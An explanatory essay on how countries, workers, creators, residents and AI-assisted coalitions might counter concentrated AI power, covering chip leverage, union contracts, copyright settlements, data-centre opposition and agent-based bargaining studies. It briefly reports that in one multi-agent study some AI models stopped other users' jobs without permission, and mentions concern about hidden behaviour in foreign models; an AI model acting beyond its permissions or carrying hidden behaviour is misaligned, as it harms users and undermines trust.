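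Taiwan could do the most damage by cutting off chip supplies, since TSMC has no real substitute, but it has the least freedom to do so. TSMC earns most of its revenue from American customers, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese attack. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. TSMC's position may therefore help Taiwan discourage an invasion, but it is of little use in bargaining with Washington.

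There is better evidence that a shortage of memory can hold a country back. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. South Korea would find it much harder to use memory against the United States. Its manufacturers would lose their best customers, the American company Micron makes the same kind of memory, though in smaller amounts, and US troops help defend South Korea against the North.

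A coalition could make a threat to withhold exports more credible by sharing its cost. Suppose a US ban on chip sales to a joint project would cost each of ten countries 10, or 100 in total. Halting ASML's exports in response would cost 60, of which the Netherlands would bear 50 and the other nine countries 10 between them. If there is an 80 per cent chance that Washington backs down, the coalition expects to save 80 and should go ahead. The Netherlands expects to save only 8, so it would not take part unless the others paid it at least 42. They could afford to, since they expect to save 72 and would still be 20 better off after paying the 42 and their own 10. Without an agreement on compensation, Washington can reasonably assume that the Dutch will not act.

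Leicht wants a coalition to prepare this kind of threat, which he calls a "coercion shield", and to use it only to keep chips flowing to the project. Nvidia would then have a reason to lobby Washington on the coalition's behalf, because it needs the machines and memory more directly than the government does. Brookings advises against using these positions to apply pressure, since this would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It would prefer both sides to remember that each could hurt the other. This approach is less risky from day to day, but it depends on American officials considering their allies' importance, which they apparently did not do in June.

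### Relying on Chinese open-weight models

Any country can already use open-weight models without joining an alliance. One country's use does not leave less for others, so nobody has to divide the models up, and free riding does not harm other users. Open-weight models have also weakened the commercial case for a joint general-purpose model, since governments would be spending billions on something their companies can download for free.

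However, most of the strongest open models are Chinese. A government that switches to them depends less on American companies but relies on Chinese developers to keep releasing new ones. Those developers could charge for the next version or keep it private, or Beijing could order them to. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they may face pressure to stop releasing their best models openly. If releases stopped while the best open models were four months behind the closed ones, and nobody else improved them, the gap would be 16 months a year later.

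Abecassis and colleagues think developers will probably stop publishing open models once these become good enough to help attackers, because security agencies will press them to. Some licences also restrict military or commercial use, which matters more for an army than for a shop. Security services may object to a Chinese model in a power grid even if its licence allows any use and it runs on local machines, because they can't easily check it for hidden behaviour.

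These are good reasons to keep a second source, but not to avoid Chinese models altogether. A model that never improved again would still be useful for translating documents for years. Governments could share the cost of testing the models, storing copies and keeping enough chips to run them during a cut-off, which would be far less than the cost of a frontier lab. If the releases ended, they could also keep training the last open model themselves. That would require a smaller version of the joint project, but its members would start from a model that somebody else had paid to build.

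## Can workers, creators and users bargain collectively with AI companies?

Most people own no chips and have no treaty partners, but AI companies and their customers still need things that ordinary people supply. If enough people agree to withhold those things, they may get better terms.

| Group | What it can withhold | What the other side can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Labour | Hire other people or automate the work |
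| Writers, artists and publishers | New work, and permission to use old work | Use copies it already has, or similar work by others |
| Users | Subscriptions, and records of their conversations | Rely on its other customers |
| Residents and local governments | Land, permits and power connections | Build somewhere else |

Users have the weakest position. If a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month cancelled together, the company would lose $240 million a year, about six days' worth of what Anthropic pays to rent Colossus 1. Most of them would probably move to a competitor, so a boycott can hurt one company but hardly affects the industry. Users who don't join the boycott also benefit from any concessions, which is Olson's free-rider problem. No users' group seems to have negotiated a contract with a large AI developer, whereas workers, creators and residents have all won something.

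### The case for bargaining over data

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) start from the fact that copying information costs almost nothing, and competition pushes its price down towards that cost. People who produce information can therefore earn a living only if something limits copying, such as copyright, secrecy or the effort of understanding and reusing a complicated text. AI removes much of that effort, because a model can extract what is useful from millions of documents, including the facts and ideas that copyright does not protect.

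The gains then go mainly to whoever has the capital to act on the information. Producers earn less, so they produce less information or keep more of it secret, while the richest companies can afford to buy still more. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme outcome a "capital singularity", in which one or a few actors hold most of the capital and information. This outcome is speculative, and they do not estimate its likelihood, but producers could have good reason to bargain even if it never happens.

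They argue that publishing everything freely would not help, because the actors with the most capital would still gain the most. They want trusted organisations to hold the rights of many producers and negotiate payment, permitted uses and reporting.

A simple example shows what producers could gain by bargaining together. Suppose an AI model is worth 100 to its developer with 100 similar archives, and 100 × (n / 100)^0.1 with only n of them. The first archive then adds far more value than the last.

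| Archives that withdraw together | Loss to the developer | Loss per archive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 6.7 | 0.13 |
| 90 | 20.6 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |

By withholding their text together, all 100 archives can threaten the developer with ten times the loss per member that one archive can threaten alone. Half of them can threaten hardly more per member than one can, because the developer still has the other half's text. The exponent is invented, but any model in which each additional text adds less value gives a similar pattern.

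Copies that the developer already has weaken the group's threat in the same way as archives that refuse to join. If the developer has copies of 90 of the 100 archives and can go on using them, the whole group can withhold only the other ten, and its threat falls from 100 to about 1. Substitutes, including text written by other AI models, also weaken the threat. Producers therefore have much more bargaining power if they hold new work or records that outsiders have never seen.

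Vincent and colleagues consider competition law the most basic obstacle, since sellers who jointly set terms may look like a cartel. They want regulators such as the US Federal Trade Commission to declare such joint bargaining legal. They also ask producers to block companies from collecting their work without negotiating first, and researchers to develop better ways to measure how much a piece of data contributes to a model, so that each side can judge an offer. They admit that organised workers could become a cartel themselves, which is close to Stigler's objection to Galbraith.

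They consider regulation and open models insufficient alternatives. Regulators face companies with a lot of political influence and would have to coordinate across borders. Open models help less if the best models stay closed or if using open ones takes a lot of capital.

### What Hollywood's unions won

The best-known bargain over AI came from a 148-day strike in 2023 by the Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the resulting contract barred studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and from making writers use AI. Studios also had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave to writers. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck the same year and won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of its members.

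The writers got much less on AI training. Their 2026 contract keeps the 2023 rules and adds that studios must notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026). Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) reports that the studios did not commit to paying anything.

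The difference comes from what writers can withhold. Studios need new scripts every week, so a strike hurts them quickly. A licence covers scripts the studios already have, and the AI developers that might buy a licence took no part in the negotiations.

The 2023 strike also contributed to a $122 million loss in the writers' health plan in 2023 and 2024 by reducing the amount of work, according to TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026). In 2026 the guild made health care its priority and obtained $321 million in new contributions, mostly from studios. It also accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one, so its AI terms will probably stay unchanged until May 2030.

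Members of the actors' union ratified a four-year contract in June 2026 that their leaders say protects them against AI-generated synthetic actors. Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that more than 90 per cent of the votes were in favour, though only about 19 per cent of eligible members voted. NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has negotiated human oversight of AI-assisted journalism. Spanish law entitles workers' representatives to information about the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions.

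### $3,000 a book

Authors have won money directly from an AI developer, but through a lawsuit. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission. But he also ruled that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. It had faced possible damages of hundreds of billions of dollars at trial, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

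Another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. It covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026).

The case largely avoided the free-rider problem because it was a class action. It included all rights holders whose books qualified unless they opted out, so three authors could start a case that settled the claims of hundreds of thousands. The judge awarded their lawyers more than $101 million, which gives lawyers a reason to organise such cases even when no single author could afford to.

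The $3,000 a book was for piracy, though, not for training. Alsup had also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. At an assumed $30 a copy, buying all 482,000 books would have cost about $14 million, a hundredth of the settlement. Dozens of similar lawsuits are still under way, and other courts may disagree with him. If they agree, an author whose book is on sale will have little left to withhold from AI companies.

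### Licences sold by groups

Publishers are also trying to sell rights together without suing. In March 2026, the British non-profit Publishers' Licensing Services began asking publishers to join a collective licence for AI training and search. Its main appeal is convenience, because negotiating with the owner of every specialist journal would be slow for AI companies. *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that a partner agency was in early talks with AI companies. In the United States, the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC, 2026) extended its annual licence for universities to cover use of texts in their internal AI systems from July. It also offers a separate licence for training.

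The Internet Licensing Collective signed Yahoo as its first licensee in November. Yahoo pays a fee linked to its revenue to use members' articles in Scout, its AI search engine. According to Digiday's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of 'Spotify-like' collective AI content licensing model*, the collective keeps each AI company's payments in a separate pool.

Suppose a general search engine pays a collective $10 million for a million uses of articles, and a medical AI product pays it $1 million for 10,000 uses. If the collective kept the two payments separate, a medical publisher that supplied 1,000 of the medical uses would get $100,000. If it merged them and paid the same for every use, the publisher would get about $11,000 and would have good reason to leave.

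None of these groups seems to have signed up any of the largest model developers. Mather Economics, an analytics firm, used an economic model to estimate that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue, but no company has offered them that share.

Authors may also receive little of the money their publishers get from AI companies. News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026) describes a deal in which HarperCollins reportedly splits the fee equally with authors who agree to take part. Bloomsbury is reportedly offering authors 20 per cent, and a few other publishers reportedly earn millions without letting authors opt out.

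British creators have had more success in blocking a policy. The government had proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. Of 10,112 people and organisations that answered an online consultation, 3 per cent supported this option and 88 per cent wanted licences to be required in every case. People chose whether to respond, so the figures do not measure public opinion. In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for the opt-out proposal, but it has not ruled out an exception for commercial AI training.

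### Towns that refused data centres

Residents have blocked or delayed data center investment worth far more than creators have been paid. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 75 US projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in that quarter. PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026) puts the 2025 total at $156 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) give later figures, McLaren's from another tracker, Relae.

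| Period | Projects | Planned investment | What the tracker counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled |

The last row counts only cancellations, so it does not show that opposition weakened. Relae counted only seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

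On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Citizens had started more than half of the measures, and one campaign group estimated that technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1, as Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports. Many of the limits are modest, with some applying only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts and others lasting 180 days. A much stricter measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban, which voters can reverse, on data centres that use over 100,000 gallons of water a day.

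Residents have several advantages over authors and users. They live near one another, they would bear the noise and the higher bills, and the law already lets their local government decide whether to grant a permit that the developer needs.

A developer can go to another town, though. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) found that US developers started 28 per cent less capacity in the third quarter than in the second, but October was the second-biggest month on record. About 58 gigawatts are under construction, compared with 65 already operating. ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) predicts a sharper slowdown from 2027, with large training sites moving to federal land, remote places with their own power, and countries such as Canada.

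Statewide pauses leave developers fewer places to build. New York has imposed a one-year pause on environmental permits for new sites of 50 megawatts or more, and nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. Together these states have 41 per cent of planned US capacity.

A shortage of data centres may also help the largest companies. Lawyers writing in The National Law Review expect existing sites to face less competition and perhaps charge higher rents, and ABI Research sees investment shifting towards the hyperscalers and other developers that can pay for their own power. A campaign that stops a data centre can therefore protect a town but also concentrate ownership of compute.

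Sometimes residents get a better project instead. In 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre because of its possible effects on an aquifer. Google withdrew the design and said a new one would use air cooling (Marciniak, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*).

### Did unions change who got the money?

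These bargains are too recent to show whether collective action shifts income in the long run. American unions have a much longer record, but official surveys did not ask people about membership until 1973, when unions were already in decline. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst and colleagues, 2021) covers the earlier decades using more than 500 opinion polls, mostly by Gallup, from 1936 to 1986. The polls contain about 980,000 responses on whether a household had a union member.

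Union households had 10 to 20 per cent more income than similar non-union households throughout the period, and the advantage was larger for less-educated and non-white workers. To estimate the effect on inequality, Farber and colleagues modelled an America without unions. They gave more weight to the kinds of household that were underrepresented among non-union households, until the non-union group resembled the whole population, and then compared its Gini coefficient with the real one.

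At the height of union membership, the actual Gini coefficient was 0.025 lower than the counterfactual estimate. By this method, unions account for 23 per cent of the fall in household inequality between 1936 and 1968, and their decline accounts for about 10 per cent of the rise since then. The method assumes that unions affect only their members' incomes and that union households have no hidden differences from other households that affect income.

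Farber and colleagues therefore also looked at two events that made organising easier. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave unions legal protection, and during the Second World War the National War Labor Board promoted them in factories with defence contracts. In states whose industries were more exposed to these policies, union membership rose and inequality fell, and both changes lasted. Defence production for the Korean War, when the government did not promote unions in this way, had neither effect, so wartime factory work alone is unlikely to explain the result.

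Union membership grew fastest when the government protected organising, which supports Vincent and colleagues' emphasis on the law. This is weaker evidence about whether data producers would do equally well, because an AI model keeps working after the people whose writing trained it object, whereas a car factory in 1940 stopped when its workers left.

### When leaders no longer need people

All these bargains depend on somebody needing what people can withhold. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could remove that need, a condition they call human redundancy. Historically, people have kept a stake in institutions because those in charge needed them as workers, customers, soldiers and officials. If machines fill these roles, then in Emerson's terms the stronger side has found another source of what it needs, and people do it little harm by refusing to cooperate.

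The argument also applies to senior people. Heads of state have needed generals and senior officials, and company leaders have needed boards and executives, any of whom could turn against them. In August 1991, Soviet commanders declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A leader with loyal AI systems in place of those commanders would not have needed their cooperation.

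Some of this is already visible in the labour market. Marciniak cites a study which found that freelancers in occupations highly exposed to AI, including those with good records, lost work and income after the release of ChatGPT and image generators.

One reply is that partial automation can increase the power of the workers who remain. If machines do nine of the ten kinds of work a port needs, the people who do the tenth can still stop the port, and there are fewer of them to organise. But once a machine can do the tenth job too, they lose this power almost at once. Workers may therefore keep winning good contracts until shortly before they can no longer win any, so their recent successes don't refute the argument.

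Companies' need for customers with money to spend gives workers only weak protection. Vincent and colleagues cite Henry Ford's principle of paying workers enough to buy the product, but a company that receives 1 per cent of consumer spending gets back about one cent of each extra dollar it pays in wages. Companies can also sell to governments, to the rich and to one another.

The power to refuse consent for data centres gives people better leverage, because data centres will need land and electricity even if they need no workers. But a town's refusal works only while officials and courts enforce it. If a government can override local permit decisions and no longer depends on people to carry out its orders, the town cannot stop construction.

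AI developers could also refuse in place of soldiers and officials. In its dispute with the Department of War, Anthropic would not give up its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, two areas where a person might otherwise have refused. However, this gives the veto to a few companies, and a government can change suppliers, as the Department did.

The most practical response is to turn temporary bargaining power into something more lasting, such as legal rights or shares in the companies. The Wagner Act's effects lasted for decades. But the share of workers in unions has fallen since the 1950s even though the Act remains in force, and any legal right needs someone willing and able to enforce it. The objection therefore seems right that bargaining power will decline, though nobody knows how fast or whether some kinds of human work will remain essential.

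### Owning AI resources in common

People who can't stop others from building AI might still own some of it together. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had managed them for generations without a private owner or a government in charge. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the rules she found in the successful cases to AI. Members must know who belongs and what they share, take in proportion to what they contribute, and have a say in changing the rules. They also need monitoring and penalties that start small and increase.

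Members have to ration shared chips but not a shared dataset. The problem with a dataset is that somebody has to clean it, store it and check its licences, and members may leave that work to others.

Several kinds of commons exist or have been proposed:

- In a data trust, a trustee manages pooled data on behalf of the people it describes. In a data cooperative, the members own and run the pool, much as they would a credit union.
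- The US National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC give researchers access to publicly funded computers. Governments set most of the rules, so these are closer to public services than to Ostrom's commons.
- BigScience, a volunteer collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers, released an open model called BLOOM in 2022 after training it on a French public supercomputer.

BLOOM shows that a commons can build a large model, but with far less computing power than frontier labs use. It had 176 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 chips, the equivalent of about 120 H100s. By the end of 2025, the smallest of the five frontier labs was using the equivalent of more than 600,000 H100s.

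In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, says he wants a much larger research commons, funded with public, philanthropic and company money. He concedes that even a well-funded commons would have a smaller budget than the largest private labs, but hopes that scarcity would push its researchers towards methods the labs overlook. Researchers at a meeting called Open Frontier resolved to create the commons, but Konwinski doesn't give a budget for it.

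Vincent and colleagues also suggest a data commons that is free to everyone except market leaders. This would help small developers without subsidising the companies they compete with. The commons' members would have to decide what happens when a small developer trains a model on the data and then sells itself, or the model, to a market leader.

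## Does AI make a counterweight cheaper to organise?

Workers, authors and residents won their bargains partly because somebody had already paid to organise them. Unions had members and staff, lawyers expected a share of the settlement, and towns had councils. AI might let groups without such help organise for much less. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute with a private deal if transaction costs were low enough. These are the costs of finding partners, reaching an agreement and enforcing it, and they usually prevent such deals. Randall Holcombe uses the same idea to explain elites, whom he describes as the people whose transaction costs are low enough for them to bargain with one another and shape policy in their own favour.

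### Five costs of organising

AI reduces some of the costs of organising a large group much more than others.

| Cost | What AI can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people with a shared interest | Search records and write to each person individually | Many people ignore strangers |
| Learning what they want | Interview thousands of people and summarise their answers | The summary may misstate someone's view |
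| Agreeing on terms | Draft proposals, predict who would accept them and redraft | Members may disagree about who gets what |
| Collecting contributions | Ask, remind and take payments | Each member still gains by letting others pay |
| Enforcing the agreement | Monitor members and manage deposits | Someone must be able to punish a party that breaks its word |

A half-hour conversation with each of 10,000 people takes 5,000 hours, which would cost $125,000 at $25 an hour. A chatbot can hold these conversations for far less. But the last two costs come mainly from people's reasons for not paying or not keeping their word, and a chatbot doesn't change those reasons.

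### Ten thousand residents and a factory

The best-known case for AI-run bargaining is *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (Krier, 2025). Seb Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an AI agent that carries out multi-step tasks for them and has detailed information about their preferences. A street might charge a fee for diesel fumes because a child with asthma lives there, and a delivery lorry's agent would either pay the residents or take another route. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for all of them.

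Krier expects some residents to hold out for absurd sums. To prevent this, he proposes a bargaining club in which each member privately enters the least they would accept and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that members would have no reason to exaggerate, because a high entry could make the deal fail and everyone receives the same price.

That is true of most members, but not of the one whose entry sets the price. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 60, and all three must agree. The common price has to be 60 each, or 180 in total. The second owner can't change that price by entering 30, but the third can raise it to 70 each by entering 70, provided the developer will pay 210.

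In a group of 10,000, hardly anyone can expect to set the price, so most members may as well be honest about what they would accept. But requiring everyone to agree becomes very expensive. If 9,999 members would accept $100 and one wants $5,000, a common price that everyone accepts comes to $50 million instead of $1 million. The group could let 90 per cent of its members decide for the rest, but the member who wants $5,000 would then have to accept $100. Krier would discourage extreme claims by taxing people on the value they state, so an owner who claims $10 million to block a building would owe tax on $10 million.

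The residents also need a legal right they can sell. Suppose the extra emissions would earn the factory $1.5 million and cost each of the 10,000 residents $200, or $2 million altogether. If the residents have a right to refuse, the factory would have to pay them at least $2 million, so it drops the plan. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents must pay it at least $1.5 million, or $150 each, to stop it. The factory does not increase its emissions in either case, as Coase's argument predicts, but in the second case the residents are at least $1.5 million poorer. They also have to collect the money from people who would each prefer their neighbours to pay. Krier accepts that agents cannot decide who should start with which right, and leaves that to democratic politics.

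### Cheaper campaigns and conditional pledges

Olson's problem therefore returns even when bargaining is easy. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, each would gain 50 if everyone paid 20 towards a campaign, but one person's payment raised their own gain by only 0.05. Now suppose AI does most of the campaign's work, so that 2 from each person achieves the same result. Each payment still raises the payer's own gain by only 0.05, leaving them 1.95 worse off. Someone who cares only about their own gain has reason to pay only if the payment falls below 0.05, a four-hundredth of the original 20.

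People who give out of duty should still contribute more readily when the cost is lower.

A conditional pledge addresses free riding more directly. Each person promises to pay only if at least a certain number of people sign. If results grow in proportion to payments, each signer gains 0.05 for every person who signs. Signers therefore benefit when more than 400 people sign if the cost is 20 each, or more than 40 if it is 2. Cheaper organising makes a large difference once people can make conditional pledges, because much smaller groups can benefit.

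Suppose the pledge costs 20 and takes effect at 900 signatures. The table shows one person's net gain from signing and from staying out.

| Others who sign | Signs | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 898 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 899 | 25 | 0 |
| 900 | 25.05 | 45 |

The pledge protects people from contributing to a campaign that fails, but they are still tempted to stay out of one that will succeed without them. Requiring all 1,000 signatures would remove that temptation, but a single refusal would then end the campaign.

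AI agents could help choose the number. Each person would tell their agent the smallest group they would be willing to join, and software would look for the largest group that meets every member's minimum. If five people answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6, the first four can form a group, and the fifth stays out. Five people could work this out on paper, but 10,000 people choosing among several possible campaigns would need software.

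Another danger is that nobody signs because nobody expects anyone else to. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser pay signers a small bonus if the pledge falls short. With a bonus of 1, a person who expects the pledge to fail does better by signing. In the example, the organiser could lose up to 899 and would need to earn that back from successful campaigns.

### Deposits and proof

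Someone also has to make sure that signers keep their promises. If they promised money, a neutral party can hold each signer's 20 in escrow, release it if enough people sign by the deadline, and return it otherwise. That party would also have to check that each signature belongs to a different real person. Boycotts and strikes are harder, because a promise to stay away can't be held in escrow. Members could instead put down a deposit that they lose if the group catches them breaking the promise. If a member would gain 20 by breaking the boycott and the group catches half of those who do, the deposit has to be more than 40 to deter them.

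Krier relies on escrow, public reputations and, where those fail, the courts. But courts may refuse to enforce a pledge between sellers because of competition law.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a programme of nearly £50 million to help agents keep agreements without relying on a central platform. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) describes two sets of tools for this. Secure hardware is practical now but gives weaker guarantees than programmable cryptography, which is still too slow or costly for many uses. With such tools, an agent could prove that it has bound itself to a future action, or that it has deleted information such as a borrower's financial history. Members of a coalition could tell a shared agent the least they would accept without the company on the other side being able to obtain the figure.

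None of this is ready for large groups. ARIA plans to test agents in an Arena, a physical site in Britain where they will run small businesses that trade with one another. It planned to open the site in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027. Samuele Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an earlier ARIA-funded project on whether agents that distrust one another can design, negotiate and follow their own rules.

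There is some evidence that agents cooperate when something enforces their agreements. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six AI models play four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate, but each player does better by being selfish. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every combination of models three times. The table's last column runs from 0 per cent, when everyone is selfish, to 100 per cent, when everyone cooperates.

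| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each player chooses once | 7% |
| Reputation | Players meet new partners and see their past choices | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and again | 59% |
| Mediator | Players may let a mediator choose for them, following a plan that everyone can see | 70% |
| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

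The mediator works much like a conditional pledge. It can cooperate for the players who have handed it their decisions if there are enough of them, and otherwise play selfishly for them. Players proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, mediators and contracts both led to nearly full cooperation.

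The games had only two or three players, though, and the software carried out every contract automatically. The results suggest that selfish agents will use a reliable enforcement system if they have one, but they don't show that agents can build one for thousands of people.

### Agreeing on what to ask for

A group has to agree on a demand before it can pledge money towards it. The best evidence that AI can help groups agree comes from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested with 5,734 people in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

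People in small groups wrote their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One AI model used these opinions to draft many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election. The group criticised the winning statement, and the system wrote new versions. Each question took about 15 minutes.

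Just over 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The lead is modest, but the AI wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. The groups were also less divided afterwards. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such a system could in principle serve very large groups, although the experiments used small ones. According to the same paper, participants need ways to check that the system represents them fairly, since they can't easily see how a language model reaches its predictions.

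*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports the scholar Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation. The more practical problem for an alliance is that participants had nothing to lose by agreeing. Endorsing a paragraph about the voting age is easier than agreeing to pay a particular share of a lawsuit's costs.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested a more ambitious idea, in which agents discuss issues while their users are away. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and writes an opinion, then proposes and ranks statements for the group. The public website had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions at the time of the study.

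The agents sounded too much alike. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, so the comparison is rough. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 who used an agent hosted by the site ever revised an opinion.

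Krier's coalition of 10,000 would have a serious weakness if its members' agents mostly repeated their model's usual views. The coalition might threaten a boycott that its members wouldn't join, and a company that knew this would ignore the threat.

A bargaining demand also has to be specific. Low and colleagues asked two AI judges to score statements from ten discussions on whether a policymaker could act on them. The site's own winning statements scored 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5, and statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge found the specific statements much less representative of the agents' views, but the other found little difference, so it is unclear how much agreement a group loses by naming an amount and a deadline.

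### One agent each, or one for everybody

Krier assumes that each person's own agent will bargain with everyone else's. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent serving all the users, across five AI models and 77 scenarios in which people shared something scarce. The table gives the results for one model, Claude Opus 5, when the separate agents could message one another.

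| What users shared | Measure of success | One agent for everybody | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding changes to software | Value of changes added, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% | 71% |

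In a fourth setting, agents jointly ordered food or booked trips, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents. The separate agents almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when it ordered only 47 to 67 per cent of the time.

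Larger groups also had a problem like Olson's. In the computing example, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6-sol. Paliskara and colleagues used different scenarios for each group size, so size may not explain the whole drop. Some models also stopped other users' jobs without permission, although Opus 5 never did.

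Several simple changes helped. In the clinic, firmer booking instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84. In the computing example, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. Claude teams did better with any kind of lead than without one. When the lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight outperformed the single agent, but teams of sixteen did not.

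These agents were dividing something scarce among their users, which is harder than opposing a common adversary. But a successful alliance also has to divide its gains, so the results are relevant. They suggest that a coalition would work better with a shared agent or a leader than with thousands of agents negotiating as equals. A shared agent has the same drawback as the common board to which the smaller firms might hand their chips, because members have to trust it to put the group's result ahead of their own. The leader that ranked jobs by value would leave some users with nothing.

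Negotiation between agents also costs money. Running 74 of the scenarios once each, with separate Opus 5 agents, used about 3.4 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), or about 46 million per scenario. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, each scenario would cost about $46. That would be cheap for a dispute with a factory, but far too expensive for ARIA's example of a lorry that causes two pence worth of pollution, unless prices fall by a factor of thousands.

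Agents built on the same model may also make the same choice at the same time. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between shared resources, and a group that divided itself well could complete eight jobs. When researchers gave each agent in a group a different number, the average rose from 6.00 to 7.25 jobs for a model called Sol and from 5.04 to 7.25 for Gemini. Giving all nine Sol agents the same number reduced their average to 5.12. Agents built on a third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever numbers they were given. A coalition could therefore sometimes improve its agents' work just by giving them different roles.

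### Participation in protest movements

Movements that oppose governments need far more from their members than a signature. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. Their main explanation was that nonviolent campaigns attracted many more people, and that large, varied crowds made soldiers and officials more likely to refuse orders.

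Chenoweth later noticed that campaigns almost never failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population actively took part at their peak. In a country of 10 million, that is 350,000 people. This is a historical pattern, with exceptions in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain after 2011, and it may partly reflect people being more willing to join a movement that already looks likely to win.

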